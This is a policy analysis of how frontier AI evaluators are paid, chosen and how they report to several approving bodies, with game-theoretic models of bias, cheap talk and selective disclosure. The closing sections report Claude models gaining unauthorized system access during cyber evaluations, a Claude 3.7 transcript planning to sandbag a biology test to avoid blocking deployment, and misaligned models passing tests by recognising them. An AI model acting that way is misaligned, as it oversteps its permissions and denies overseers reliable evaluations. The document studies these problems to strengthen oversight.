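Frontier evaluators are funded by a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers, according to Brundage and colleagues. OpenAI writes in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its outside assessors compensation, as direct payment or free use of its models, and that some decline it. It also says that no payment depends on the result. Such a policy removes the most direct conflict of interest, but OpenAI still decides whom to invite next time.

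Developers also have a lot of say over what happens to the findings. OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with the testers of unreleased models. Under one excerpt, the assessor's work and the terms of the contract count as OpenAI's confidential information. Assessors may use their work for research, but they need OpenAI's written approval to publish it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI says that evaluators can publish freely if they test a model independently after its release, but need approval if they test it before release. OpenAI also has the final say over what goes into its system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

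These clauses seem aimed at publication, but their wording also covers confidential briefings. An assessor that promises not to disclose its work to others can't simply give it to an agency that votes on the release. Another excerpt allows legally required disclosures if the assessor tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the process. A law that introduced joint sign-off would therefore need to require evaluators to report to every approving body. Otherwise the developer could end up deciding whether reports are public or private.

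Approving bodies would also have trouble working out how biased an evaluator is. Brundage and colleagues write that contracts vary from case to case, that regulators rarely see them, and that developers sometimes do not name the evaluator. In the example, the agency has to guess *t* without knowing who is being paid, how much, or what happened to earlier evaluators that reported unfavorable results.

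Evaluators have begun to write their own rules. Eight organizations, including METR and the research institute RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. According to Brundage and colleagues, its first standard, AEF-1, prohibits payment that depends on results, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and protects their freedom to choose their own methods. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) add in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that the Forum's conditions cover access to models and when evaluators should withdraw. A developer can accept all these conditions and still choose and pay its own evaluator.

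Brundage and colleagues go further than AEF-1, and they demand more of audits that claim to give more assurance. At the lowest level of assurance, ordinary disclosure of conflicts of interest is enough. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors should also have a range of clients, published terms of engagement, and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers. The third level is the first at which someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit, and they consider it very difficult to reach today. At every level, lead auditors should hold no direct shares in the company, and auditing firms should keep consulting work separate.

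They also wanted to see progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, but there has been little. In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues wrote that frontier companies still choose and pay their own evaluators, and that the White House accord of 2026 endorses this arrangement. Illinois passed a law in July that requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, but each developer must hire its own auditor.

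### Taking the choice away from the developer

Kalkar and colleagues propose a system similar to Gujarat's. Developers would have to pay into a common fund, and a separately governed administrator would assign the evaluators. A developer could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it could not pick another. Evaluators would compete for the work by submitting a test plan, and would be paid for carrying it out. They would get no bonus for a favorable result or for finding more failures. An evaluator with a financial interest in finding failures could be as unreliable as one that wants the model released.

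The developers would still pay, but that is less of a problem than it sounds. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that support the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products, but they can't take an application to a more lenient agency. If an approving body or a standards organization sets the pass mark, the advance plan also brings the arrangement closer to Li and Xu's fixed test.

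It matters whether the fund is compulsory. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a voluntary fund that frontier companies would pay into, started by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Such a fund could be set up quickly and would be steadier than philanthropy. But a few large contributors could close it by leaving, and every evaluator would know that. Kalkar and colleagues see the same weakness in the trust that pays for Meta's Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta can't take back the original $130 million, but the board depends on the company for further funding.

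Assigned evaluators can still be careless, or hope for a job with the developer later. Repeat checks address this. If an evaluator gains $150,000 by slanting a report, and checks expose one slanted report in five, the penalty has to be at least $750,000 to remove the temptation. If checks expose only one in ten, it has to be $1.5 million. A small evaluator might not be able to pay that, but losing the right to do such work could cost it more. Kalkar and colleagues propose setting aside money for repeat evaluations, with neither the developers nor the original evaluator able to block its use. They also propose that an oversight body inspect some evaluations at random, along with the most consequential ones and any that attract credible complaints. There are so few frontier releases each year that checking nearly all of them might be affordable.

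Governments could instead pay for the evaluation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that the US Defense Department bring in federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. The centers' agreements with the government restrict their other work, so they don't depend on developers for funding, and they already have secure buildings and technical staff. The proposal responds to a 2026 executive order that lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the classified standard for dangerous cyber capabilities and decide which models meet it. The paper acknowledges that adding an assessor would take time and money.

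Publicly funded evaluators can also be biased. A government that wants its country's companies to stay ahead may favor releases, and one that fears a scandal may be too strict. Strictness is the smaller problem for an approving body, because the body can still believe a strict evaluator's recommendations.

Brundage and colleagues suggest insurers as another source of funding, since an insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay for it. This seems promising for ordinary accidents. But an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit, so it has less reason to care how bad a catastrophe would be beyond that point. Brundage and colleagues decline to recommend a particular way of paying because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform.

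### Whether reputation is enough

Reputation can keep an evaluator just credible enough to be useful to the developer. A defender of the present system could argue that developers have no reason to hire an evaluator that approving bodies don't believe. The example partly supports this. At *t* = 0.7 the evaluator's report is useless to the developer, so an evaluator that wants to stay in business has to keep its *t* at 0.6 or below. But this argument gives it no reason to go below 0.6, and at 0.6 the agency gains nothing on average from listening.

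It also works only if people eventually find out who was wrong. If an evaluator calls a risky model safe and nobody happens to misuse it, the evaluator looks right. If something goes wrong, the evaluator can say it never put the risk at zero. And when an approving body refuses a release, nobody learns whether the model would have been harmless. Credit-rating agencies had far more feedback, since they rated thousands of bonds and could see which ones defaulted.

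*Rating the Raters*, a 2009 paper by Jérôme Mathis, James McAndrews and Jean-Charles Rochet, models whether concern for reputation keeps credit rating agencies honest. In the model, it does so only if a large enough share of an agency's income comes from sources other than rating complex products. Otherwise the agency is strict until it has built up trust, then exploits that trust by rating too leniently. Specialist AI evaluators are poorly placed to meet this condition. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions consider a firm's independence threatened when a single client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. They think AI auditors may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier developers.

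Brundage and colleagues also want many more qualified auditors, so that no developer or government has to rely on only a few. More competition could make evaluations less reliable while developers still choose their own evaluators. When the rating agency Fitch took business from its two larger rivals, the rivals' ratings rose and became worse at predicting defaults, as Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn reported in 2011 in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* New evaluators would be more useful if someone other than the developer were already assigning the work.

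## Approving bodies with different aims or different knowledge

### Bodies that differ only in strictness

The amount of evaluator bias that joint sign-off can tolerate depends on the strictest approving body. If the board's limit is 0.5 and the agency's is 0.3, the evaluator's *t* can be at most 0.6, as before. Adding a third body with a limit of 0.2 lowers the maximum to 0.4.

An evaluator with a *t* of 0.5 would persuade the first two bodies but not the third. The new veto therefore reduces the board's expected gain by 0.125 and the agency's by 0.025. The agency may still welcome the veto if the evaluator can commit in advance to a simple pass mark. This evaluator would choose a pass mark of 0.5 if it faced only the board and the agency, but it must choose 0.4 to satisfy the third body. That change raises the agency's expected gain from 0.025 to 0.04 and lowers the board's only from 0.125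 to 0.12.

More vetoes can have this effect even if no body is stricter on average than the others. Li and Xu show that an evaluator who doesn't know the limits should act as if it faced a single body whose limit is the lowest in the group. Suppose each body has a 90% chance of a limit of 0.3 and a 10% chance of a limit of 0.2. For an evaluator with a *t* of 0.7, a pass mark of 0.6 is worth 0.24 if every body accepts it, while a pass mark of 0.4 is worth 0.20 and is always accepted. With one body, the evaluator chooses 0.6, because its expected value is 0.9 × 0.24, or about 0.22. With two, that expected value falls to 0.81 × 0.24, or about 0.19, so the evaluator chooses 0.4.

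Public messages have no advantage in any of these cases, for the evaluator or for the bodies, because the same wording reassures them all.

### Opposed aims

A defence agency might want a model released only if it is highly capable, while a safety regulator wants it released only if it is not. If capability is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the agency might require an expected capability of at least 0.6 and the regulator one of at most 0.4. They are then conflicting allies in the sense of Du and colleagues, and requiring both to approve leads to deadlock, whether the evaluator reports publicly or privately.

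Suppose the two bodies are more flexible, so that the defence agency gains the capability minus 0.4 and the regulator gains 0.6 minus the capability. If nobody tests the model, both expect a capability of 0.5 and approve. Now suppose an evaluator knows the exact capability and gains from the release of any model with a capability above 0.3, because capable models sell better. It proposes only those models, so a proposal raises the expected capability to 0.65, and the regulator refuses.

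A proposal is bad news to a body whose aims oppose the evaluator's. Li and Xu show that, when gains and losses are proportional to the state, such a body will refuse every proposal if it would have refused without any information. The regulator in this example would have approved without any information, so the evaluator can keep its vote by learning less. If the test shows only whether capability exceeds 0.2, a proposal implies an expected capability of 0.6 and both bodies approve. The defence agency then expects to gain 0.16 and the regulator nothing, compared with 0.10 each if nobody had tested the model. If the regulator's losses grew at an increasing rate as capability rose, the evaluator's best test for winning the regulator's vote alone would pass only models in a middle band of capability.

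The developer could also split the decision by offering the defence agency the full model and asking the regulator to approve a weaker version for everyone else. Each body then decides about its own product, so the two-audience model of Farrell and Gibbons applies instead of the voting model. An evaluator tempted to exaggerate the model's capability to the defence agency and understate it to the regulator might report honestly only when it reports publicly.

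### Voting as if one's vote decides

So far we have assumed that the approving bodies know only what the evaluator tells them. In practice an agency or an auditor may run its own tests, and then each body has to think about what the others have found.

Suppose three bodies start with even odds that a model is dangerous. Each privately runs a test that is right 80% of the time, and each will approve if the chance of danger is at most 0.3. A body whose test shows danger would refuse if it were deciding alone, because its estimate is then 80%. But under joint sign-off its vote changes the outcome only if the other two approve. If they approve only after a safe result, the body should assume that they both got one. With one "danger" result and two "safe" ones, the chance of danger is

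(0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.2,

so the body approves against its own test.

All three bodies can reason like this, and if they always approved, their votes would carry no information. In the symmetric equilibrium, a body with a "danger" result approves about 8% of the time, the rate at which it is indifferent between approving and refusing. The table compares this with two alternatives. Each body gains 0.3 from the release of a safe model and loses 0.7 from the release of a dangerous one.

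| How the bodies vote | Safe models released | Dangerous models released | Each body's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own test | 51% | 0.8% | 0.074 |
| Each votes as if its vote decides | 55% | 1.9% | 0.075 |
| They share all results, then vote | 90% | 10% | 0.098 |

The argument comes from *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998), which applied it to juries that must convict unanimously. The paper shows that the unanimity rule can make both kinds of error likely, and that a larger jury may convict more innocent people. Likewise, if the number of approving bodies rises from three to twelve and they don't share results, they release 4.3% of dangerous models instead of 1.9%, and 49% of safe ones instead of 55%. Each body relies more on the others to catch a problem. Twelve bodies that pooled their results would release 98% of safe models and 0.4% of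 dangerous ones.

People vote this way, at least in the laboratory. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* tested groups of three or six people in a similar position and found that, under a unanimity rule, many voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence. The theory predicted individual votes better than it predicted the groups' decisions.

Voting one after another doesn't solve the problem. Dekel and Piccione show in *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections* that under unanimity the equilibria are essentially the same whatever the order. A body that votes last and sees two approvals learns only what it would have assumed anyway, because its vote matters only if the other two approve.

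Sharing results solves the problem. All three bodies can then see that a single "danger" result leaves the chance of danger at 20%, and that two would raise it to 80%. So the case for one meeting is stronger when the bodies have their own tests, provided they use the meeting to pool results as well as to hear the evaluator. An evaluator that wants every model released also gains, because the overall chance of release rises from 28% to 50%. However, the bodies now release 10% of dangerous models instead of 2%. That suits bodies with a limit of 0.3, but it would not suit people outside the meeting who bear more of the harm than the bodies do.

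### Whether the bodies will tell each other the truth

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) responds to the case against unanimity with models in which jurors can talk before they vote, or a split jury can end in a mistrial. In either case, jurors can vote sincerely under fairly general conditions, and if they do, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule.

But the bodies' reports to each other are cheap talk too. Suppose the board and the auditor still have a limit of 0.3, but the agency's is 0.15, and the board's test shows danger. The board's report matters only if the other two results are safe, because otherwise the agency will refuse whatever the board says. If they are safe and the board tells the truth, the chance of danger is 20%, and the agency refuses a release that the board wants. If the board says "safe", the agency thinks that all three results were safe,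 puts the chance of danger below 2%, and approves. So the board will lie, and the agency should not believe the board when it says "safe".

A small difference in limits may do no harm. With three such tests, the chance of danger can only be about 2%, 20%, 80% or 98%, so bodies with limits of 25% and 30% would agree on every combination of results and could be honest with each other. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2006) proves more generally that, under unanimity, members share everything only if they all know that they will always want the same decision. *Deliberation and Voting Rules* finds that majority rule, on balance, leads to more sharing and fewer errors.

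This weakens the argument for a common meeting in the cases where people would want several approving bodies. A government adds a second body partly because that body might object to something the first would approve. That difference also gives the first body a reason to withhold its worst result from the second.

### When another body's approval is bad news

One body's approval is good news for the others in the jury example, but it can be bad news when the bodies have opposed aims. This can block releases that would benefit everyone.

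The defence agency and the regulator from the earlier example might face a release with a 40% chance of being worth 1 to each of them, a 30% chance of being worth 1 to the defence agency and −2 to the regulator, and a 30% chance of the reverse. If neither body knows anything more, each expects to gain 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.1, so both approve.

Suppose the regulator now runs a private test that shows whether a release would hurt it. It vetoes the releases that would, so the defence agency's vote matters only for the rest. Those are good for both bodies with probability 4/7 and bad for the defence agency with probability 3/7. The defence agency would expect to lose about 0.29 by approving, so it refuses everything, including the 40% of releases that both would have wanted. Telling the defence agency the test result would not help, because it already assumes that the result was favorable to the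 regulator. A second test, showing the defence agency whether a release would hurt it, would help. Each body would then veto only the releases that hurt it, and each would expect to gain 0.4.

*The Political Economy of Zero-Sum Thinking* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2025), which Du and colleagues mention, finds more generally that information scattered among voters can lead to deadlock. An evaluator that wants every release can't break the deadlock in this example by anything it says, publicly or privately, because it would tell the defence agency that the release was good for the agency whether or not that was true.

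### An evaluator facing a body with its own knowledge

The proof that private messages are useless under a shared vote assumes that the evaluator always knows which message is most persuasive. This assumption may fail when an approving body has its own information, because the most persuasive message can then depend on what the body already knows. Du and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case, and the following example shows that its conclusion can reverse.

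Suppose there is a 50% chance that an early version of the model had a serious flaw, which the developer has since fixed. The agency knows from an incident report whether the flaw existed. It wants to learn whether the evaluator's testing was thorough, and it approves only if it puts the chance of thorough testing at 60% or more. Thorough testing always gives the right answer about the flaw, and poor testing is right half the time. The testing is equally likely to have been thorough or poor, and nobody, including the evaluator, knows which. The board doesn't know whether there was a flaw. It fears embarrassment if an old flaw comes to light, so it approves only if it puts the chance that there was one at 60% or less. The evaluator wants the release in every case, and proposing it takes almost no effort.

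If the evaluator reports privately, it tells the agency what it found. Its finding matches the agency's own knowledge three times out of four. After a match, the chance that the testing was thorough is 0.5/0.75, or 67%, so the agency approves. A lie would match only one time in four, so the evaluator tells the truth. The board hears nothing about the flaw, so it still puts the chance of the flaw at 50% and approves. The release goes ahead 75% of the time, and both bodies expect to gain.

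If the report has to be public, mentioning a flaw loses the board's vote. The evaluator therefore writes "no flaw" whatever it found, so the agency learns nothing about the quality of the testing and refuses every release. Private reporting is better here for the evaluator, the agency and the board. Farrell and Gibbons described this subversion for separate decisions. It appears under joint sign-off because the agency can compare one sentence of the report with something it already knows.

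I built the example to produce this result, and a board worried about embarrassment might reasonably insist on knowing. But an agency could realistically have classified intelligence or its own test results, and that's the best reason I can see for keeping part of a briefing private.

### Briefing one body first

An evaluator that reports privately can also choose the order in which the bodies receive its results. Governments already care about order. The United States, for example, has asked to test new models before Britain does. Order makes little difference to a vote among equally informed bodies, but it matters when reading the evidence takes effort.

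*Consensus Building* (Caillaud and Tirole, 2007) studies a sponsor who needs approval from a group and can give its members a detailed report. The report contains real evidence, unlike cheap talk, so any member who takes the time to read it learns whether the project would benefit them. The sponsor can show the report to one member and use that member's approval to persuade the next, which Caillaud and Tirole call a persuasion cascade.

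Suppose each body gains 1 from a release that is good for it and loses 1 from one that is bad for it, and that reading the report reduces its payoff by 0.1. The release has a 60% chance of being good for the auditor and a 40% chance of being good for the agency. Any release that is good for the agency is also good for the auditor. Without more information, the agency would refuse. If the evaluator gives the report only to the auditor, the auditor reads it and approves 60% of the time. The auditor's approval raises the agency's chance of gaining to 0.4/0.6, or 67%, so the agency approves without reading the report.

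If both bodies get the report, the agency reads it and approves only the 40% of releases that are good for it. The auditor no longer needs to read the report, because the agency's approval is proof enough. Sharing the report therefore reduces the evaluator's releases by a third. It also raises the agency's expected gain from 0.2 to 0.3 and lowers the auditor's from 0.5 to 0.4. Public reporting now hurts the evaluator but still benefits the agency, the stricter body, which the evaluator would prefer not to read the report.

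A cascade works only if the first body has real doubts. If the auditor were 95% sure of gaining, reading the report would not be worth the effort, so it would approve without reading it and the agency would learn nothing from its approval. Caillaud and Tirole conclude that a sponsor can be worse off with a more enthusiastic supporter. An agency told that the board supports release should therefore ask whether the board had any reason to examine the report closely.

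Cascades also mean that an extra veto can make approval more likely. Suppose reading the report lowers a body's payoff by 0.3, and the agency has only a 25% chance of gaining. On its own, the agency would neither read the report nor approve. If an auditor with a 40% chance of gaining is added, it will read the report. Its approval raises the agency's chance of gaining to 0.25/0.4, or 63%, and the agency approves too. The chance of release rises from zero to 40%, whereas in the cheap-talk examples an additional veto could only make approval harder.

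### Bodies that compare their briefings

An evaluator that controls what each body knows can do even better by leaving each unsure whether the other has read the report. Suppose the board and the agency each have a 40% chance of gaining, and if one gains, the other has an 80% chance of gaining too. Gains and losses are again 1, and reading the report lowers a body's payoff by 0.1. If the evaluator openly asks one of them to read the report, the release goes ahead 40% of the time.

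If it makes its requests in secret, it asks only the board to read the report in five cases out of sixteen, only the agency in another five, and neither in the other six. A body that gets no request thinks the other may be reading carefully, and the chance is just high enough to make approval worthwhile. The release then goes ahead 62.5% of the time. In the six cases with no request, both bodies approve a report that nobody has read, and each loses 0.2 on average.

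This scheme fails if the two bodies talk. As Caillaud and Tirole point out, two members who were both left out would want to tell each other so, and would then refuse to approve the release. A list of who received the full report and who read it would be enough to protect them, so they need not exchange any secrets about the model.

A fuller comparison of private briefings is harder to arrange. In a cascade, an auditor that has read the report and wants the release has no more reason than the evaluator to pass the report on to the agency, which might object. If the defence agency and the regulator receive contradictory accounts of a model's capability, the defence agency may claim that it heard the same account as the regulator. Conversation is therefore a weak safeguard when the bodies' aims differ, and exchanging copies of the reports is much better.

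In the example of the old flaw, however, the same exchange would do harm, because the evaluator would stop mentioning flaws to either body once the board could read the agency's copy.

Bodies may also hide their own results because they worry about how they look to outsiders. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2016) models a committee of two in which each member wants an outside observer to think them competent. The status quo changes only if both agree. An expert member always knows the right decision, while an ordinary member is right more often than not. When they talk in secret, members tell each other what they think and how sure they are. If the observer can watch, an ordinary member won't admit to being unsure, and won't change position for fear of revealing it.

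If half of all members are experts and ordinary members are right 60% of the time, a committee that deliberates in secret wrongly approves 10% of dangerous models and wrongly refuses 10% of safe ones. An observed committee wrongly approves 4% of dangerous models but wrongly refuses 36% of safe ones. Someone who cares mainly about preventing dangerous releases might prefer the observed committee, although it makes worse use of what its members know.

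Fehrler and Hughes tested the model in a laboratory. As predicted, committees made more mistakes under observation, although members revealed more than the theory predicted. Committees made about as many mistakes when the observer could see only how each member had voted as when the observer could see the whole discussion. The theory had predicted that showing only the votes would change nothing, because the discussion was still private.

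## Findings that the approving bodies can check

Suppose the evaluator backs its report with logs, transcripts or working exploits. It cannot forge this evidence, but it can leave some of it out. The bodies then have to judge what a gap in the evidence means, which can be easier than judging whether a statement is true.

### Why silence becomes bad news

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied a seller who can either prove how good a product is or say nothing. According to the summary in *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers* (Wang, 2015), they found that a seller with a good product discloses everything to stand out.

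The same reasoning works for an evaluator and an agency. Suppose the danger is again equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agency sets the strictness of the safeguards equal to the danger it expects. The evaluator always wants the mildest safeguards possible and can prove the exact danger it found. If it stays silent about any danger above 0.5, the agency responds to silence with a strictness of 0.75, so an evaluator that found 0.6 does better to prove it. Once every evaluator that found less than 0.75 does this, silence implies an average danger of 0.875, and an evaluator that found 0.8 does better to prove its result too. This process, which economists call unraveling, stops only when silence implies a danger of 1.

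The evaluator's bias does no harm when the agency can check the findings. In the approve-or-refuse version, an agency with a limit of 0.3 can refuse every model unless it sees proof that the danger is below that limit. An evaluator that wants every model released will supply the proof whenever it can. The agency's expected gain is then 0.045, as much as it could get if it knew everything, while cheap talk from the same evaluator gave it no gain. Under joint sign-off, proof that satisfies the strictest body also satisfies the others, so the evaluator can show it to them together or one at a time.

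### How an evaluator can still hide things

The agency in this example refuses when it hears nothing, but a board with a limit of 0.6 and an expected danger of 0.5 would approve. The evaluator can therefore show the board nothing, whatever the test found, and have every model approved. Even an evaluator with a very safe model has no reason to show its result, so the board never comes to treat silence as a sign of danger. The board gains 0.1 on average, but it would gain 0.18 if a rule obliged it to refuse whenever it was shown no proof.

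Unraveling also requires the agency to know that the evidence exists. The accounting theorist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a manager can hide bad news if investors think there may be no news to report. Go back to the agency that sets a strictness, and let *h* be the chance that the evaluator has evidence. An evaluator with evidence now hides any danger above some level *s*, and the agency answers silence with exactly *s*. For this to be an equilibrium, *s* must equal the average danger in all the silent cases, innocent and guilty, which gives

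*hs*² − 2*s* + 1 = 0, or *s* = (1 − √(1 − *h*))/*h*.

If *h*, the chance that the evaluator has something to show, is 75%, the evaluator hides every danger above 2/3. Raising *h* to 96% only moves that threshold to 5/6, so a 4% chance of having nothing to show is enough to conceal which models are in the most dangerous sixth.

An evaluator can create this doubt by not running a test, or by running it more often than it reports. Suppose a model breaks into a network on 20% of attempts. A batch of ten attempts will contain no break-ins about 11% of the time. An evaluator that secretly runs ten batches has a 68% chance of getting at least one with no break-ins, and every log in that batch will be genuine. The agency can rule this out only if it knows about all the runs, for example because the evaluator must register each one beforehand.

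Redaction is a milder problem because readers can see that something has been removed. But developers also redact harmless material to protect trade secrets, and readers cannot tell whether a redaction hides a danger. The same arithmetic applies as before. If secrecy would force the developer to redact a finding a quarter of the time regardless of what it showed, the developer can also redact every danger above 2/3, and readers should treat a redaction as a danger of 2/3.

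### When two bodies read the same silence

Proof also changes what happens when two bodies make separate decisions. If an evaluator's claims can't be checked (cheap talk), a public meeting could make it honest even when neither body could believe it in private. This is called mutual discipline. *Lobbying with two audiences* (Koessler, 2008) shows that mutual discipline cannot occur if the evaluator can prove what it knows. In that case, both bodies may learn everything from private reports but not from a public one.

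In the earlier example of mutual discipline, the evaluator's payoffs from honesty were (3, −1) with the agency and (−1, 3) with the board, with the safe state first. The evaluator wants the agency to believe that the model is safe and will prove this whenever it is true, so the agency can take silence to mean danger. The evaluator wants the board to pay for more tests and would prove any danger to it, so the board can take silence to mean safety. Both bodies therefore learn the truth in private and would learn nothing more from a public meeting.

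Suppose the payoffs are now (1, −3) and (−3, 1). The evaluator still wants to show the agency the good news and the board the bad news, so private reports still reveal everything. In a public meeting, though, both bodies see that the evaluator is silent and have to draw the same conclusion from it. The evaluator gets 1 − 3 = −2 if it reveals that the model is safe and also −2 if it reveals that the model is dangerous, so it prefers to say nothing.

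The evaluator's payoff from silence depends on what the bodies do when it reports nothing. Suppose the chance of danger is 50%, the agency sets strict conditions only if that chance is above 70%, and the board pays for tests if it is above 30%. If the evaluator stays silent, the agency sets mild conditions and the board pays, so the evaluator gets 1 whether the model is safe or dangerous. The bodies cannot force it to speak by agreeing to assume that a silent evaluator's model is dangerous. An evaluator with a safe model would still stay silent, because it would get 0 from silence and −2 from reporting.

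Koessler finds that the sender always prefers the public meeting in cases of this kind, but may prefer either setting in other cases. An evaluator that offers to address all the bodies together may therefore be choosing the setting in which it has to reveal less. Joint sign-off removes this temptation if silence leads to refusal, because the evaluator then wants approval from both bodies and can't get it from either by staying silent.

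### Evaluators bound to report whatever the test shows

The bodies could also take away the evaluator's choice of what to show by requiring it to design the test openly in advance and report the result truthfully. This is stricter than the fixed pass mark discussed earlier, where the evaluator could still lie about the result. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analyzed this case for a single listener in 2011 and called it Bayesian persuasion.

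Suppose that half of all models are dangerous, and that the agency approves if the chance of danger is at most 30%. An evaluator that wants every release can design a test that passes every safe model and 3/7 of the dangerous ones. After a pass, the chance of danger is

(0.5 × 3/7) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 3/7) = 0.3,

so the agency approves, and 71% of models reach the market. The same evaluator could not have persuaded the agency of anything by cheap talk. But the agency gains nothing, because the evaluator has made the test just good enough to win its vote. If the agency gains 0.3 from a safe release and loses 0.7 from a dangerous one, a test that passed no dangerous models would be worth 0.15 to it.

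The agency also has to understand how the test works. Wang points out that the model otherwise reduces to cheap talk, because the evaluator would use a test that passes everything and the agency would rightly ignore it.

Wang extends the model to a group that votes. With public persuasion, all the bodies see one result. With private persuasion, the evaluator runs the test separately for each body, and each sees only its own result. If the board, the agency and the auditor each have the 30% limit and all three must approve, the evaluator can again use public persuasion to get 3/7 of dangerous models released, or about 43%. With private persuasion, it can use a laxer test that passes a dangerous model about 75.4% of the time, because the model now has to pass three times, and 0.754³ is again about 43%.

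The private arrangement depends more on what each body expects of the others. A single pass on the laxer test leaves a 43% chance of danger, so each body approves only because it assumes that the other two also saw a pass. If each expects the others to refuse whatever they see, it can rely only on its own result, so it refuses too. This is also an equilibrium, and in it no model is released. Wang finds that private results of this kind never serve the sender, here the evaluator, better than public ones under any voting rule. The cheap-talk ranking therefore also holds when the evaluator cannot lie, at least if the private results are independent of one another.

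Wang also shows that requiring more test runs can be useless. Suppose a rule requires three runs and lets every body see all three results. The evaluator can respond by using the laxer test, and 43% of dangerous models still pass every run. The bodies would do better to set the test themselves than to require more runs.

Private results can be better for the voters. Wang's condition for this is that the voter whose support completes the required number is no stricter than the others are on average. When every body must approve, that voter is the strictest one, so the condition holds only if all the bodies are equally strict.

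Chan and colleagues reach the opposite ranking for majority rule. They let the evaluator coordinate its private reports and assume that voting for release brings a personal loss. Suppose 40% of models are safe, each body gains 1 from a safe release and loses 1 from a dangerous one, and release requires approval from two of the three bodies. The agency and the auditor also each lose 1/3 from public criticism if they approve, whatever the outcome. The board has no such loss.

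With a public report, one of the two approvals must come from the agency or the auditor, which both need a two-thirds chance that the model is safe. The evaluator can therefore pass all the safe models and a third of the dangerous ones. The board needs only an even chance of safety, so each pass reassures it more than necessary.

Private reports let the evaluator use up this surplus. If the model is safe, the evaluator tells two of the three bodies, chosen at random, to approve. If the model is dangerous, it tells two bodies to approve in four cases out of nine, always the board and one of the other two. When told to approve, the agency and the auditor each still see a two-thirds chance that the model is safe, and the board now sees an even chance. All three follow the advice, so the share of dangerous models released rises from 33% to 44%.

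An evaluator that was free to lie could not use this scheme, because it would tell two bodies to approve every dangerous model as well, and they would then ignore its reports. The private reports are persuasive because of the binding rule, even though that rule looks like a safeguard.

This reversal does not occur when every body must approve the release. As with cheap talk, the evaluator could replace its private reports with one public announcement, made exactly when all the private reports would have won approval, and every body would still approve. In the example, the evaluator could get at most a third of the dangerous models past all three bodies, whether it reported publicly or privately.

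In *Modes of Persuasion toward Unanimous Consent* (2018), Arjada Bardhi and Yingni Guo examine a different restriction. A project needs every voter's approval, and each voter has its own concerns about it. The evidence shown to a voter can depend on everyone's concerns under "general persuasion", but only on that voter's own under "individual persuasion".

Suppose the agency worries about cyberattacks and the auditor about biological weapons. A model has a 50% chance of a flaw in each area, independently, and each body approves if the chance of the flaw it worries about is at most 30%. With a single overall verdict, the evaluator can pass every flawless model and three quarters of those with exactly one flaw, so 62.5% of models reach release. If the cyber verdict may depend only on cyber results, and the biological verdict only on biological ones, each verdict can pass every model without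 the flaw it covers and 3/7 of those with it, so 51% reach release. Both figures stay the same if the two bodies read each other's reports, so separating the findings restrains this evaluator regardless of who reads them. But separation also lets through 18% of the models with both flaws, all of which the overall verdict stopped.

Bardhi and Guo find that under general persuasion the strictest voters gain nothing, while the more lenient ones gain. Under individual persuasion, the sender gives some voters no information, some full information and the rest partial information, and the strictest voters get the best information.

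### Which parts of an evaluation can be checked

An approving body can check only the material it receives, and the evaluator may not know everything its own records contain. In July 2026, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other people's systems during cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the company came across a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in it. Having to hand over the full record helped uncover this incident before METR had reviewed the transcripts.

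Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found nothing else as severe. No agency has the staff to repeat that review by hand. It would have to inspect a sample or rely on another AI model, in which case part of the check would again depend on trust.

Evidence also tends to prove danger more firmly than safety. A working exploit proves that an AI model can break into a system, but nothing proves as firmly that it can't. In the formal model, an evaluator that finds a danger of *x* can prove that the danger is at least *x*, but not that it is at most *x*. Unraveling then fails for an evaluator that favors release, because it can't prove good news and the approving bodies learn nothing from its silence. An evaluator that favors strict safeguards would show every danger it found, so its silence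 would be reassuring. I think this is a good reason to give at least one evaluator an interest in finding problems, since it can exaggerate an opinion but can't invent an exploit.

A low score can result from weak testing, but a model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a transcript in which Claude 3.7 notices that a high biology score would prevent its deployment and plans to answer some questions incorrectly, but then answers correctly.

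They also calculate how much the value of a test depends on whether the model can recognize it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a coding model is misaligned, meaning that it has aims its developer did not intend, and that a misaligned model would write insecure code in a random 1% of tasks. If the model passes 1,000 tests, the chance that it is misaligned falls below 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned model can recognize tests and behaves well in all of them, the chance stays at 50%. An agency that reran the tests would get the same scores and learn nothing more. The conclusion that the model is aligned could therefore be wrong even if the logs were genuine and complete and the result reproducible.

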